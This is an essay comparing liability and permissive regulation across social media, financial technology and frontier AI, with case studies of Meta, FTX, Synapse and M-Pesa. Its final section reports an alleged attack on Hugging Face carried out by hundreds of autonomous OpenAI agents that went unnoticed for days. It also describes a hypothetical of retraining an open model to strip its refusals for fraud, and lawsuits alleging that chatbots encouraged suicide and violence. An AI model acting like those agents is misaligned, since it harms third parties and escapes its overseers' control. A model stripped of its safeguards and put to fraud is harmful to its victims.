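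In the first half of 2025, the Meta team that vetted suspicious advertisers had a guideline not to cost the company more than 0.15 per cent of its revenue. That was about $135 million out of $90 billion, according to *Facebook and Instagram are paradises for scammers, reveal Meta’s internal documents*, the technology blog Manual do Usuário's summary of Horwitz's article. A Meta spokesman told Reuters that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

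Meta had also compared its likely fines with its revenue. It expected penalties of up to $1 billion, according to the newspaper Gulf Times, which reprinted the investigation. Yet it was earning $3.5 billion every six months from just the scam ads with the most legal risk. Removing those ads would have cost Meta $7 billion a year in revenue and saved it at most $1 billion in fines. The $135 million guideline was less than 4 per cent of six months' revenue from these ads.

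Meta called the 10 per cent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" but declined to give a newer one. It told the British consumer group Which? that user reports of scam ads had fallen by more than half in 15 months, and that it had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025. The documents also show that Meta planned to reduce its income from scams but worried that an abrupt cut would upset its business projections. A second Reuters investigation found a similar pattern in China. Fortune (2025) reports that Meta's Chinese advertisers brought in about $18 billion in 2024 and that, according to internal documents, about $3 billion of it came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other prohibited ads.

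Meta acted against scams, but let the loss of revenue influence how fast it did so. A company that put safety first would not have done this. The fines Meta expected were much smaller than the revenue at stake, so a company that responded only to incentives might well have done the same.

Private lawsuits did little to close the gap. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit let two victims of scam ads sue Meta for breaking promises in its terms of service, but held that Section 230 barred their negligence claim. Because the suit could proceed only on Meta's own promises, a platform that had promised its users less would have faced less legal risk.

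### The verdicts of March 2026

A woman known in court as K.G.M. began using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11, two years below Instagram's minimum age. She testified that she would run to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had, and that she developed depression and body dysmorphia, a preoccupation with flaws in her appearance. On 25 March 2026, when she was 20, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and made Meta responsible for 70 per cent, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Snap and TikTok had settled with her before the trial.

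The companies pointed to medical records that described abuse at home, and noted that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. But the jury only had to decide whether her compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her problems, not whether the platforms were the only cause. It also had much more evidence about her than a survey average would have provided.

Jurors also saw internal documents about young users. One read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps. Zuckerberg testified that safety had always been a priority, and asked why people would "keep using the product" if they were not having a good experience.

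Andreessen's argument about market discipline is reasonable for most products, because people stop buying bread that makes them ill. But K.G.M. complained that she could not stop using social media. If a product harms some customers by making it hard to leave, the company may take their continued use as a sign of satisfaction.

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about how safe children were on its platforms, including from sexual predators. In August the judge in the same case found that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million for treatment and prevention. According to Tech Policy Press, he called its platforms "a significant contributing cause" of a teenage mental health crisis in the state. That conclusion goes further than the National Academies in 2023 thought the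 research allowed, although the judge had also heard evidence about Meta's conduct.

### Getting past Section 230

In both cases the lawyers avoided blaming Meta for what its users posted. New Mexico sued over Meta's own design choices and statements, and Section 230 has never protected what a company itself says. In Los Angeles, K.G.M.'s lawyers sued over features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters. They argued that Meta and Google had built defective products, like cars with bad brakes.

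The design argument had failed for Herrick, but it succeeded in another case two years later. Snapchat offered a filter that displayed a user's speed, and three young men died in a car that had reached more than 120 miles an hour while one of them was using it. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let their parents sue, because the claim concerned a tool that Snap had made and would have been the same if nobody had posted anything. (Families suing the makers of AI chatbots have since made similar claims about design.)

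Infinite scroll is a harder case than the speed filter, because people scroll to see what others have posted. Meta argued that K.G.M. was addicted to third-party content rather than to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. Judge Carolyn Kuhl disagreed and refused to order a new trial on 9 June 2026. She reasoned that Section 230 does not address the companies' design choices, and that the jury had repeatedly been told not to consider content (The American Bazaar, 2026).

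If Meta is wrong, lawyers may be able to turn many complaints about content into complaints about design, and small forums could lose the early dismissals that keep them open. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta "a terrible company" but warns the verdict's supporters to consider what they are cheering for. If Meta is right, a platform could escape liability for almost any feature, since nearly all features display something a user posted. Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), and YouTube appealed within a week.

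### The settlement with the states

The largest agreement settled a lawsuit that a group of states filed against Meta in 2023 for designing features that encouraged compulsive use, misleading the public about the risks and collecting data from children under 13. The trial began on 18 August 2026. Eight days later, before a verdict, Meta agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories up to $17.1 billion over ten years, without admitting wrongdoing. The federal judge approved the agreement the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Texas separately announced a deal worth more than $1 billion.

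Meta also agreed to change its products. Teenagers will by default be limited to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, with no access between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent lifts the block. They will no longer see like counts and can choose a feed that isn't personalized. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) adds that an independent auditor will have access to company data, systems and staff, and will report to a committee of state attorneys general.

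Some of these terms depend on Meta's competitors. Meta must pay at least $12.1 billion, but it owes the other $5 billion only if other major platforms accept comparable protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*. The daily limit will also fall to one hour if rivals agree to similar terms. Meta has the same problem as the gas company whose rival doesn't build the wall. A platform that limits teenagers to an hour may lose them to one that doesn't, so an industry-wide rule would let each company be safer with less risk of losing users to rivals.

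In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a separate case about Facebook's statements on privacy. The case arose from a personality quiz that had collected data from about 87 million profiles for Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. According to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026), the company will appeal and says the state's approach makes it "all but impossible to do business" there. On 30 October Meta settled during jury selection for a second trial in Los Angeles over harm to individual users. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap settled on 2 November. About 2,000 related lawsuits from parents and school districts were pending in March, and the agreement with the states allows such claims to continue.

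### The sums and the delay

Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026). That is about $551 million a day.

| Case | What Meta owes | Time to take in that much revenue | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| K.G.M. in Los Angeles | $4.2 million (under appeal) | 11 minutes | About nine years after she joined Instagram |
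| New Mexico, child safety | $942 million (Meta says it will appeal) | 41 hours | Under three years after the lawsuit |
| Settlement with the states | Up to $17.1 billion over ten years | 31 days | Five years after Haugen's disclosures |
| New Mexico, privacy | $25 billion (Meta says it will appeal) | 45 days | Ten years after the 2016 election |

Revenue from minors is a better measure of whether the penalty deters than total revenue, because most of the total comes from adults and the states' case was about teenagers and children. Raffoul, Ward, Santoso and colleagues (2023) estimated that Instagram earned about $4.8 billion from American users under 18 in 2022. If Meta pays the full $17.1 billion in ten equal yearly instalments, the settlement has a present value of about $10.5 billion at a discount rate of 10 per cent a year. That is a serious penalty, equal to a little over two years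 of revenue from these users, but Instagram has carried advertising since 2013.

### Too slow to deter

A defender of permissive innovation can fairly say that liability worked in the end. No legislature had to decide in 2004 what a social network should look like, and one that tried would probably have missed infinite scroll, which hardly anyone had heard of then. Once evidence accumulated, lawyers found a legal theory to fit it, juries heard both sides, and Meta agreed to change its products. Companies that design feeds for children can now see what liability they might face for making the same mistake. On this view, the main fault was an overly broad reading of Section 230, which courts have begun to correct without a licensing system.

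Delay may also have had some value because the science was uncertain. If the National Academies' caution was justified, large damages in 2015 could have punished companies for harm they had not caused. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports a related concern that the states won concessions in the settlement that would not have survived constitutional scrutiny if a law or a court had imposed them.

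But there is little sign that the prospect of paying damages made Meta careful in the 2010s. Courts had been dismissing claims like Zeran's for two decades, so Meta's managers had no good reason to expect a verdict like K.G.M.'s. Damages awarded now can't change the decisions that harmed her. Meta also caused some of the scientific uncertainty, since it had data and an experiment that outside researchers did not have.

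The scam documents suggest that the threat of liability in one part of the business did not make Meta more careful in others either. By early 2025 more than 40 states had sued Meta over harm to teenagers, yet it still planned its enforcement against scams around how much revenue it might lose. It had little reason to change this while it expected only small fines for scam ads.

For these reasons, the record is much stronger evidence that liability corrects products and pays for some of the damage than that it deters harm. An author who favors permissive innovation and also wants liability to deter harm would have to accept a narrower immunity from the start, and probably a duty to disclose safety research.

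### The five conditions in social media

Outsiders could see only part of the risk. Parents could see that a child was unhappy and always on the phone, but they couldn't see Meta's surveys. Scam victims knew about their own losses, but not that Meta expected $16 billion a year from scams and banned goods. Much of the important evidence came from Haugen, leaked documents or lawyers with the power to demand it.

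Tracing the harm to its cause was even harder. A scam victim may be able to show which advertisement led to the loss, but a depressed teenager usually has to rule out several other possible causes. New Mexico and the other states avoided much of this difficulty by suing over what Meta had told the public or done to the population as a whole.

Before 2026, the law seldom made platforms pay for harm to users. They may now have to pay regularly, but the appeals courts could still decide that Section 230 protects them from claims over infinite scroll.

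Meta was never close to being judgment-proof, but it paid years late, so its ability to pay did not by itself give it enough reason to be careful.

Meta can switch off autoplay or hide a like count without recalling anything, which makes the harm much easier to stop than an epidemic. The harm is harder to repair. Ortutay and Yu (2026) report that $420 million of the $567 million the New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay will go to treatment for young people. This may help teenagers who are ill now, but many who were ill in 2016 are already adults.

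## What happened in financial technology?

Most governments regulate banks heavily, because depositors can't see what a bank does with their money and may lose it if the bank fails. The best evidence on permissive policy in finance therefore comes from new firms that operated outside the banking rules or under relaxed ones. In four large failures, the firms or their owners collected the gains while customers or taxpayers bore most of the losses. In two cases that went better, mobile money in Kenya and a British scheme for testing new products, a regulator agreed on safeguards with the firms before they started.

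### Peer-to-peer lending in China

A peer-to-peer platform is a website that connects people who want to lend money with people who want to borrow it. In the simplest version, the platform charges a fee, and the lender takes the loss if the borrower defaults. China needed the service because its state-owned banks paid savers very little and lent mainly to large companies. In a survey of one platform's members, nearly 60 per cent had never borrowed before. From 2007 to 2015, regulators mostly left the platforms alone, partly to encourage innovation, as Chen, Deakin and colleagues recount in *Too Much Technology and Too Little Regulation?* (2021).

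Most platforms soon went beyond introducing lenders to borrowers and promised to repay lenders' principal if the borrower defaulted. Huang (2022), in *Why did the Peer-to-peer Lending Market Fail in China?*, blames competition for much of this change. A platform that warned of possible losses would lose lenders to one that promised there would be none, as long as some lenders believed every promise. In Huang's model, each additional platform makes the guarantee more tempting for the others and leaves lenders worse off. Lenders could easily switch platforms but could not tell which guarantees were sound, so competition rewarded platforms for promising safety whether or not they could provide it.

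Suppose a platform lends 100 million yuan for a year at 20 per cent and promises its investors 10 per cent, a gap one executive described to Chen and colleagues. If 5 per cent of the loans default completely, the platform collects 114 million yuan, pays out 110 million and keeps 4 million. If 15 per cent default, it collects 102 million and is 8 million short. Many platforms had very little capital. An owner who had put in 1 million yuan would gain 4 million at the lower default rate. At the higher rate, the owner would lose 1 million and the investors would lose the other 7 million.

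The owner could also hide the shortfall by paying old investors with new investors' money, so a risky business could become a Ponzi scheme without anyone planning it. Ezubao, one of the largest platforms, committed a simpler fraud by inventing projects for people to invest in. It collapsed in December 2015 with about 900,000 investors, and thousands of them protested in the streets.

Huang counted 6,292 platform failures. The owners ran off in 19 per cent of them, and regulators investigated another 6 per cent for possible fraud. In most of the rest, the owner closed the business, the platform ran short of cash or it stopped operating. Some of these cases may involve undetected fraud, but a platform could fail without a dishonest owner. Ezubao's conduct is unacceptable under every doctrine, but an owner who made a guarantee that the platform could not afford, before any regulator had clearly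 banned such guarantees, is a harder case for permissive policy.

In August 2016 the government banned guarantees and deposit-taking, capped loan sizes and required platforms to register. But the registration rules were so confusing, and changed so often, that platforms could not in practice comply. Chen and colleagues suggest that the uncertainty encouraged some borrowers to default in the hope that their platform could not sue them. The regulators therefore share the blame for the losses, because they acted late and clumsily.

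In August 2020, investors in China's peer-to-peer lending platforms were still owed more than 800 billion yuan, according to Bloomberg's *China’s Peer-to-Peer Lending Purge Leaves $115 Billion in Losses*. By November, no platforms were left. Police had recovered about a tenth of the amount owed in August by February 2021, according to Caixin's *Chinese Police Snatch Back 80 Billion Yuan From Disgraced P2P Platforms* (2021).

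A defender of permissive policy can point out that peer-to-peer lending survived in the United States and Britain. Huang attributes the difference to fewer competitors, more professional investors and stricter regulation, and the effects of these three factors are hard to separate.

Some of the Chinese firms moved into other kinds of finance. CreditEase, which had launched a platform in 2012, turned to finding borrowers for banks and selling investments to wealthy clients. In May 2026 it suddenly stopped letting clients withdraw from products worth 30 billion yuan, and in October Beijing police opened a criminal investigation, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese wealth manager CreditEase placed under criminal investigation* (2026). China tightened rules on lending through online intermediaries in 2025, and a year later the intermediaries had fewer bank partners and higher compliance costs (China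 Daily's *Internet-facilitated lending entering new phase* (2026)).

### The Paycheck Protection Program

In April 2020 the US government launched the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), which lent small businesses nearly $800 billion over 14 months so that they could keep paying their staff during the pandemic. Private lenders took the applications and the government guaranteed the loans, which it would forgive if the business spent the money as intended. Lenders earned a 5 per cent fee on small loans. From December 2020, the fee on loans of up to $50,000 was half the loan's value or $2,500, whichever was less.

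The fee on a $20,000 loan rose from $1,000 to $2,500. A lender that made 100 such loans would collect $250,000. If 23 of the borrowers were fraudsters, the government would lose $460,000 and the lender would lose nothing. A lender that caught a fraudster would have paid for the fraud check and given up the $2,500 fee.

Online lenders made less than 5 per cent of the loans in the first round and more than 80 per cent by May 2021. Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, compared the government's loan records with other data to look for four warning signs:

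- The borrower claimed to be a company but did not appear in a state's business register.
- Several businesses at one home address had received loans.
- The application implied pay per employee far above the local average for the industry.
- The borrower had reported a very different number of jobs to another relief programme.

The other programme paid more to businesses with more staff, and many borrowers reported ten employees to it but only themselves to the PPP.

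About 12 per cent of all loans had at least one of the signs, according to Texas McCombs' *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes*, and they were worth $64 billion. Among online lenders the rate was 23 per cent. The signs are grounds for suspicion rather than proof, since two honest businesses can share a house. But they tended to occur together with other oddities. In *Testimony by Professor John M. Griffin* (2022), Griffin described 938 loans to crop farmers in downtown Chicago, each for exactly $20,000. (Griffin also runs a consulting firm that investigates financial fraud.)

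Online lenders and banks attracted different customers, but the gap remained when Griffin and his co-authors compared similar borrowers. Haste in an emergency doesn't fully explain the gap either, because the rate of suspicious loans at the end of the programme was four times the rate at the start. The 12 lenders with the highest rates were all online lenders, but so were Square and Intuit, which had some of the lowest rates. Both already had many business customers and a reputation to protect.

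Staff of the Democratic-controlled House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis examined several of these firms in 2022. Blueacorn, a company set up to process PPP applications for lenders, received more than $1 billion in fees and spent $8.6 million on preventing fraud. Its former staff recalled that managers told them to review each application in under 30 seconds. At Kabbage, an older online lender, a manager told the fraud team that "the risk here is not ours – it is SBA's risk", meaning the Small Business Administration, which ran the programme. Kabbage cut the teams that reviewed suspicious loans by about half in mid-2020.

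In November 2025 a judge sentenced Blueacorn's co-founder Stephanie Hockridge to ten years in prison and ordered her to repay more than $63 million because she and others had forged payroll records and bank statements to obtain larger loans, according to SBA OIG's *Co-Founder of Paycheck Protection Program Lender Service Provider Sentenced to 10 Years* (2025). Her crime involved a small part of Blueacorn's business. A company could have followed the rules, spent less than 1 per cent of its fees on fraud prevention and still become very rich.

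*Fintech Fraud or Federal Failure?*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, blames the PPP's design, because the federal guarantee removed lenders' reason to check their borrowers. This is largely right, but it is also what the incentive assumption predicts, so the PPP is not evidence against that assumption. It is evidence against the benevolence assumption, because few of these firms did much checking when carelessness cost them nothing. One firm, Bluevine, improved its checks under pressure from its partner, a federally regulated bank, and its fraud cases then fell steeply.

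The online lenders also did some good that the fraud figures don't measure. They lent more than banks did in poorer areas and places with few bank branches, and other researchers found that they were more likely to lend to Black-owned businesses. A stricter programme would have turned away some honest owners who had no bank to vouch for them.

Taxpayers have recovered little from the lenders. In 2024 Kabbage's successor company settled federal claims about its PPP lending for up to $120 million, but it was already bankrupt, so the government had to seek payment alongside other creditors. In April 2026 the SBA (2026) sent 562,000 loans it suspected were fraudulent, with $22.2 billion outstanding, to the Treasury for collection from the borrowers.

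### FTX

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried and Gary Wang launched in 2019 and later moved to the Bahamas. Customers deposited money or digital coins, and FTX charged a fee on each trade. These fees brought in about $1 billion in 2021. An exchange can earn a good profit from such fees without using its customers' deposits.

But Bankman-Fried also owned most of Alameda Research, a trading firm, and FTX's software let Alameda withdraw far more than it had deposited. Alameda spent customers' money on investments, loan repayments, property and political donations. As with the Chinese platforms, the owners would keep any profits, while customers would bear most of any losses.

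On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a token that FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, owing them about $8 billion that it did not have. Market discipline took only nine days once the facts were public, but the money was already gone. Professional investors had put nearly $2 billion into the company without discovering the problem.

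A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024. His case challenges the benevolence assumption because he had promised to give most of his fortune to good causes and had funded research on preventing pandemics and AI disasters. Even if he was sincere, a founder who wants to give money away has as much reason to gamble for it as one who wants to keep it.

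FTX's customers did better than most people expected. Under the plan a court approved in October 2024, most of them receive about 119 per cent of what their accounts were worth on the day of the bankruptcy. This was partly luck, since cryptocurrency prices recovered and the bankruptcy managers sold FTX's stake in the AI company Anthropic, for which it had paid $500 million, for about $1.3 billion. But the plan valued accounts at the low prices of November 2022, so someone who had held one bitcoin would receive about $20,000 when a bitcoin cost more than $60,000.

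From February 2023, customers of FTX's Japanese subsidiary could withdraw all their assets. After earlier thefts from exchanges, Japan had required every exchange to register and keep its customers' assets separate from its own. In the United States, customers' money was also safe at LedgerX, a derivatives exchange that FTX had bought. Federal rules required the same separation there. The owners and their motives were the same everywhere, so the rules are the most likely explanation for the difference.

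### Synapse

Synapse was a middleman between banks and smaller companies that offered savings accounts through phone apps. The companies paid Synapse fees, and the banks gained deposits without having to find customers. Synapse's backers included Andreessen's venture capital firm.

The banks kept much of the customers' money in pooled accounts. A bank might know that it held $10 million for 5,000 people, while Synapse's records showed how much belonged to each of them. If those records added up to $13 million, the bank could not tell whose money was missing. Comparing the two sets of records cost money every day and earned no extra fees. If the records didn't match, nobody outside the firms would have noticed for a long time.

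Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024, and a month later more than 100,000 people lost access to their accounts. NBC Los Angeles reported that customers had $265 million according to Synapse's records, but the banks could find only $180 million. The court-appointed trustee, Jelena McWilliams, wrote that many customers could not afford food or basic living expenses, according to PYMNTS's *Synapse Trustee McWilliams Details New Challenges in Latest Status Report*.

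Many customers had believed that the government insured their money. Federal deposit insurance pays up to $250,000 per depositor when an insured bank fails. It did not apply here because no bank had failed, only the company that kept the records of how much money each customer owned.

The banks found more money as they worked through the records, and had returned over $187 million by November 2024, according to the Synapse bankruptcy trustee (2024). But between $65 million and $96 million still appeared to be missing, and McWilliams had not established where it went. Synapse was judgment-proof because it could not have made up the difference, and its customers had no way to see how far short it fell. A buyer had offered $9.7 million for its assets, but PYMNTS's *Synapse Bankruptcy Trustee Seeks Chapter 7 or Dismissal* reports that even this sale fell through.

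In August 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau accused Synapse of failing to keep adequate records and proposed a penalty of $1. The penalty was meant to let customers qualify for money from a fund made up of other companies' penalties. Nobody has proved that Synapse stole from its customers, but keeping poor records of their savings was enough to harm them, which makes the case more useful than FTX for judging a permissive doctrine. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had proposed a direct remedy in September 2024, a rule requiring banks to ensure daily that they knew who owned the money in such accounts.

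### Mobile money in Kenya

In 2007 Safaricom, Kenya's largest phone company, launched M-Pesa, which lets people send money by text message. A worker in Nairobi hands cash to a local shopkeeper, who credits the worker's phone. The worker sends the credit to a parent in a distant village, and the parent collects cash from a shopkeeper there. Before M-Pesa, many people sent cash with bus drivers.

Kenya's central bank let Safaricom launch its mobile money service, M-Pesa, before the country had a law on mobile money. Safaricom did not need a banking licence, but it had to hold customers' money in trust at ordinary banks and could not lend it out. It earned a fee on each transfer and, unlike Alameda or the Chinese platforms, could not increase its profit by taking risks with the deposits. Rival banks complained, and the government had M-Pesa audited, but detailed regulations came only in 2014.

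In *The Long-Run Poverty and Gender Impacts of Mobile Money* (2016), the economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack compared households in places where the number of M-Pesa agents had grown quickly with households in places where it had grown slowly. They estimated that the service had lifted 194,000 households, or 2 per cent of Kenyan households, out of poverty, and helped 185,000 women move from farming into business or retail. Jack and Suri had found a likely reason in an earlier paper. When a family without M-Pesa suffered a shock such as illness or a lost job, its spending fell by about 7 per cent, but M-Pesa users' spending hardly changed, because relatives could quickly send help.

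Critics led by Milford Bateman argued in 2019 that the poverty estimate overlooked the debts people ran up and the small businesses that failed. Suri and Jack could not randomly assign agents to villages, so some of the gain might reflect other advantages of the places where agents spread fastest. But even half the estimated effect would be a large benefit from a service that a cautious regulator might have delayed for years. Later, some phone-based lenders harassed late payers by calling their friends and relatives, and Kenya began licensing digital lenders in 2022.

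M-Pesa is probably the best example in finance for the permissive side. The central bank let a new kind of company operate before the law was ready and learned from what happened. But it also imposed the most important safeguard in advance, rather than relying on Safaricom's good intentions or on lawsuits to protect deposits.

### The British regulatory sandbox

In 2016 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, opened a regulatory sandbox. This is a scheme that lets selected firms test new products on a limited number of real customers, under relaxed rules and the regulator's supervision. The FCA agrees on safeguards with each firm. More than 50 countries have since copied the idea. (Some governments now offer sandboxes for AI.)

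Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, studied whether the sandbox helped firms to raise money. The FCA chose firms it thought promising, so simply comparing them with other start-ups would be misleading. Because it admitted firms in groups at different times, the economists could compare those that had already entered with similar ones that had not. After entering, firms raised about 15 per cent more capital and were 50 per cent more likely to raise any. They were also more likely to survive and filed more patents. A separate analysis in Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan's *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (2022) found signs of benefits beyond the firms that took part.

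These results suggest that supervision need not discourage innovation, since investors put more money into firms that a regulator was watching closely. However, Cornelli and colleagues did not measure harm to customers. By their measures, a lender that raised £2 million and then misled its borrowers would count as a success. Testing whether the sandbox made products safer would require comparing complaints, losses and compensation at sandbox firms with those at similar firms outside it. A firm may also behave better during a supervised test than it does three years later with a million customers.

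### Stablecoin law in 2026

A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed sum, usually one dollar. The issuer invests the dollars customers pay and normally keeps the interest. On $100 billion of reserves, each extra percentage point of interest earns the issuer $1 billion a year. The holders get nothing extra and may lose money if a riskier investment fails. In 2021 New York's attorney general found that Tether, the largest issuer, had falsely claimed that dollars fully backed its tokens at all times. Tether paid $18.5 million without admitting wrongdoing.

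Congress addressed this incentive in the GENIUS Act of July 2025, which takes effect by 18 January 2027. Issuers will need a licence and must hold at least a dollar of cash, short-term government debt or similarly safe assets for every dollar of tokens. Each month they must publish the contents of their reserves, have an accountant examine the figures and have their chief executive certify them. Knowingly certifying a false report carries criminal penalties. If an issuer fails, token holders have the first claim on its reserves.

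The law controls a risk in advance, but it doesn't require anyone to prove that a new kind of token is useful, and a company that meets the conditions can innovate freely within them. Many in the industry supported the law because a licence might make customers trust their tokens. The law still leaves some risk, because issuers can keep part of their reserves in bank deposits larger than the insurance limit. In March 2023 the issuer Circle had $3.3 billion in Silicon Valley Bank when the bank failed, and its token briefly fell below 90 cents. The government then protected all the bank's depositors, so Circle got its money back.

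### Which conditions held in finance

| Case | Outsiders could learn of the risk | Harm was traceable | The law made the firm pay | Payment was possible and prompt | Harm could be stopped and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese platforms | Rarely | Yes | Seldom before 2016 | No, most had little capital | Stopped late, little recovered |
| PPP lenders | Yes, from published loan records | Yes | Seldom, unless the lender broke the rules | Possible for some, but slow | Partly, by pursuing borrowers |
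| FTX | Only after a leak | Yes | Yes | After more than two years | Repaid at 2022 prices |
| Synapse | No | Only in part | Hardly | No | Most money returned after months |
| M-Pesa | Yes, by audit | Yes | Little need, since deposits were in trust | Deposits stayed available | Mostly |

Harm was easier to trace than in social media, because transfers of money usually leave records. The exception was Synapse, where the faulty records were themselves the harm. The conditions about payment failed more often. The Chinese platforms and Synapse handled many times more money than they owned, and most PPP lenders did not have to pay for bad loans.

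Thierer's case for liability works poorly for firms such as Synapse that have too little money to pay damages. Keeping customers' money separate from the firm's protects customers even then. This worked at FTX's Japanese subsidiary even though its owners were stealing from customers elsewhere. Separation would not have helped with the PPP, where the government's own money was at risk. PPP lenders would have had more reason to check borrowers if they had lost even a tenth of each bad loan. On a $20,000 loan to a fraudster, that loss would have been $2,000, still less than the lender's $2,500 fee.

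## How far do these records carry over to frontier AI?

The earlier cases are a fairly good guide to what happens when a chatbot harms a user. A court can read what the chatbot told the user and may order the developer to pay, as juries did with social media companies in 2026. The cases are a poor guide to an AI disaster that kills thousands of people, because the damage would be more than any company could pay for and a court could not undo it. Competition affects both kinds of harm by changing how much a developer gives up when it takes a precaution. Models of AI competition differ on whether it makes developers more or less careful, largely because they are based on different assumptions about who gets hurt and who can see the danger.

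### The industries side by side

| Condition | Biotechnology | Social media | Financial technology | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can learn of the risk | If they can test the product | Partly, often through leaks | Rarely before a collapse | Partly, for released models |
| Harm can be traced to the developer | Usually | Hard for mental health | Usually | Easier for chats than for open models |
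| The law makes the developer pay | Often | Rarely before 2026 | Sometimes | Undecided for injuries |
| The developer can pay, and soon enough | Mixed | Able, but years late | Often unable | Able, except for a catastrophe |
| People can stop the harm and repair it | Often stopped, seldom repaired | Easy to stop, hard to repair | Partly | Hosted models can be stopped, open ones cannot |

A hosted model stays on the developer's computers, and customers use it over the internet. The developer of an open model publishes its weights (the numbers that training produced), so anyone can download the model, alter it and run it privately.

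The table can't show how often permissive policy fails, because people remember these cases mainly for having gone wrong. If 1,000 firms launched new products under permissive rules and ten did serious damage, a historian who studied only those ten would learn a lot about how such firms fail but nothing about the other 990. Prosecutors and journalists spent years on FTX, but they have little reason to investigate a payment app that works. The table includes two successes, modified crops and M-Pesa, which partly correct for this but are too few to estimate a failure rate. It can also miss failures that nobody recognizes, such as when a patient blames a bad knee rather than a useless stem-cell injection.

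None of the three regimes was purely permissive. Four bodies had approved the trial in which Jesse Gelsinger died, Section 230 gave platforms more protection than ordinary companies have, and the American government guaranteed the pandemic loans. Thierer could fairly say that the state weakened the incentives he relies on. But a defender who blames every failure on state involvement would need to find a major industry without it, and there are few. The cases are therefore better evidence about particular incentives, such as what lenders do when someone else bears the loss, than about permissive doctrine as a whole.

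### What a developer knows

Outsiders can test a released AI model by asking it questions, much as campaigners tested taco shells for StarLink maize. They can't test a model that its developer uses only internally. They also can't see other people's conversations with a hosted model, or the developer's own test results unless it publishes them. Frontier developers publish many test results, which is more than Meta did with its research on teenagers, but they choose much of what to include.

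In most of the earlier cases, the developer knew about the danger before anyone else did, but an AI developer may not know about it. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four nonprofits filed against five AI developers in November, alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that perform tasks on their own) carried out the July attack on Hugging Face, and that OpenAI discovered it only days later.

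If that is right, a legal duty to report known dangers would not have helped during those days. The law would also have had to require the developer to monitor its own systems. The liability rules that More favours would do little to create that duty, because they depend on what a company could foresee.

### Tracing harm to a model

Chatbots leave better evidence than social media feeds do, because chat logs preserve the product's replies to each user. A parent could rarely reconstruct as exactly what Instagram had shown a child. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, told KQED in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the words "eudaimonia" (Greek for flourishing) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT.

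It is still hard to prove that a conversation caused a death. When the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, the company answered that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), it also said he had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. Meta and Google made a similar argument about K.G.M.'s medical history and lost.

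The link is weaker when a user hurts somebody else. A woman has sued OpenAI over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. This defense resembles Thierer's argument for pursuing the user rather than the service, but that argument is weaker when the company's own model wrote half of the conversation.

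With open models, the evidence may be missing. Suppose a criminal downloads one, retrains it to stop refusing harmful requests and uses it to write fraudulent letters to pensioners. The developer has no record of the conversations, and the victims have only the letters, which could have come from any of a dozen models. Even if the police recover the criminal's computer, the developer can say that someone else removed the safeguards. The developer's chance of having to pay, q in the formula for the gas company's wall, would be close to zero.

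### Lawsuits over deaths and injuries

The Raines' suit, filed in August 2025, was the first of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The Raines allege that ChatGPT isolated their son from the people he loved and became his suicide coach. In an earlier case that another family brought against the chatbot company Character.AI, the judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output.

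The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* accuses OpenAI of defective design and of failing to warn users, and brings each claim under both strict liability and negligence. Which standard applies could decide many of these cases. Strict liability for defects applies to products, and courts have usually treated software as a service (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). If courts treat ChatGPT as a service, the families will have to show that OpenAI took less care than a reasonable company would have, and nobody has settled what reasonable care means for a chatbot.

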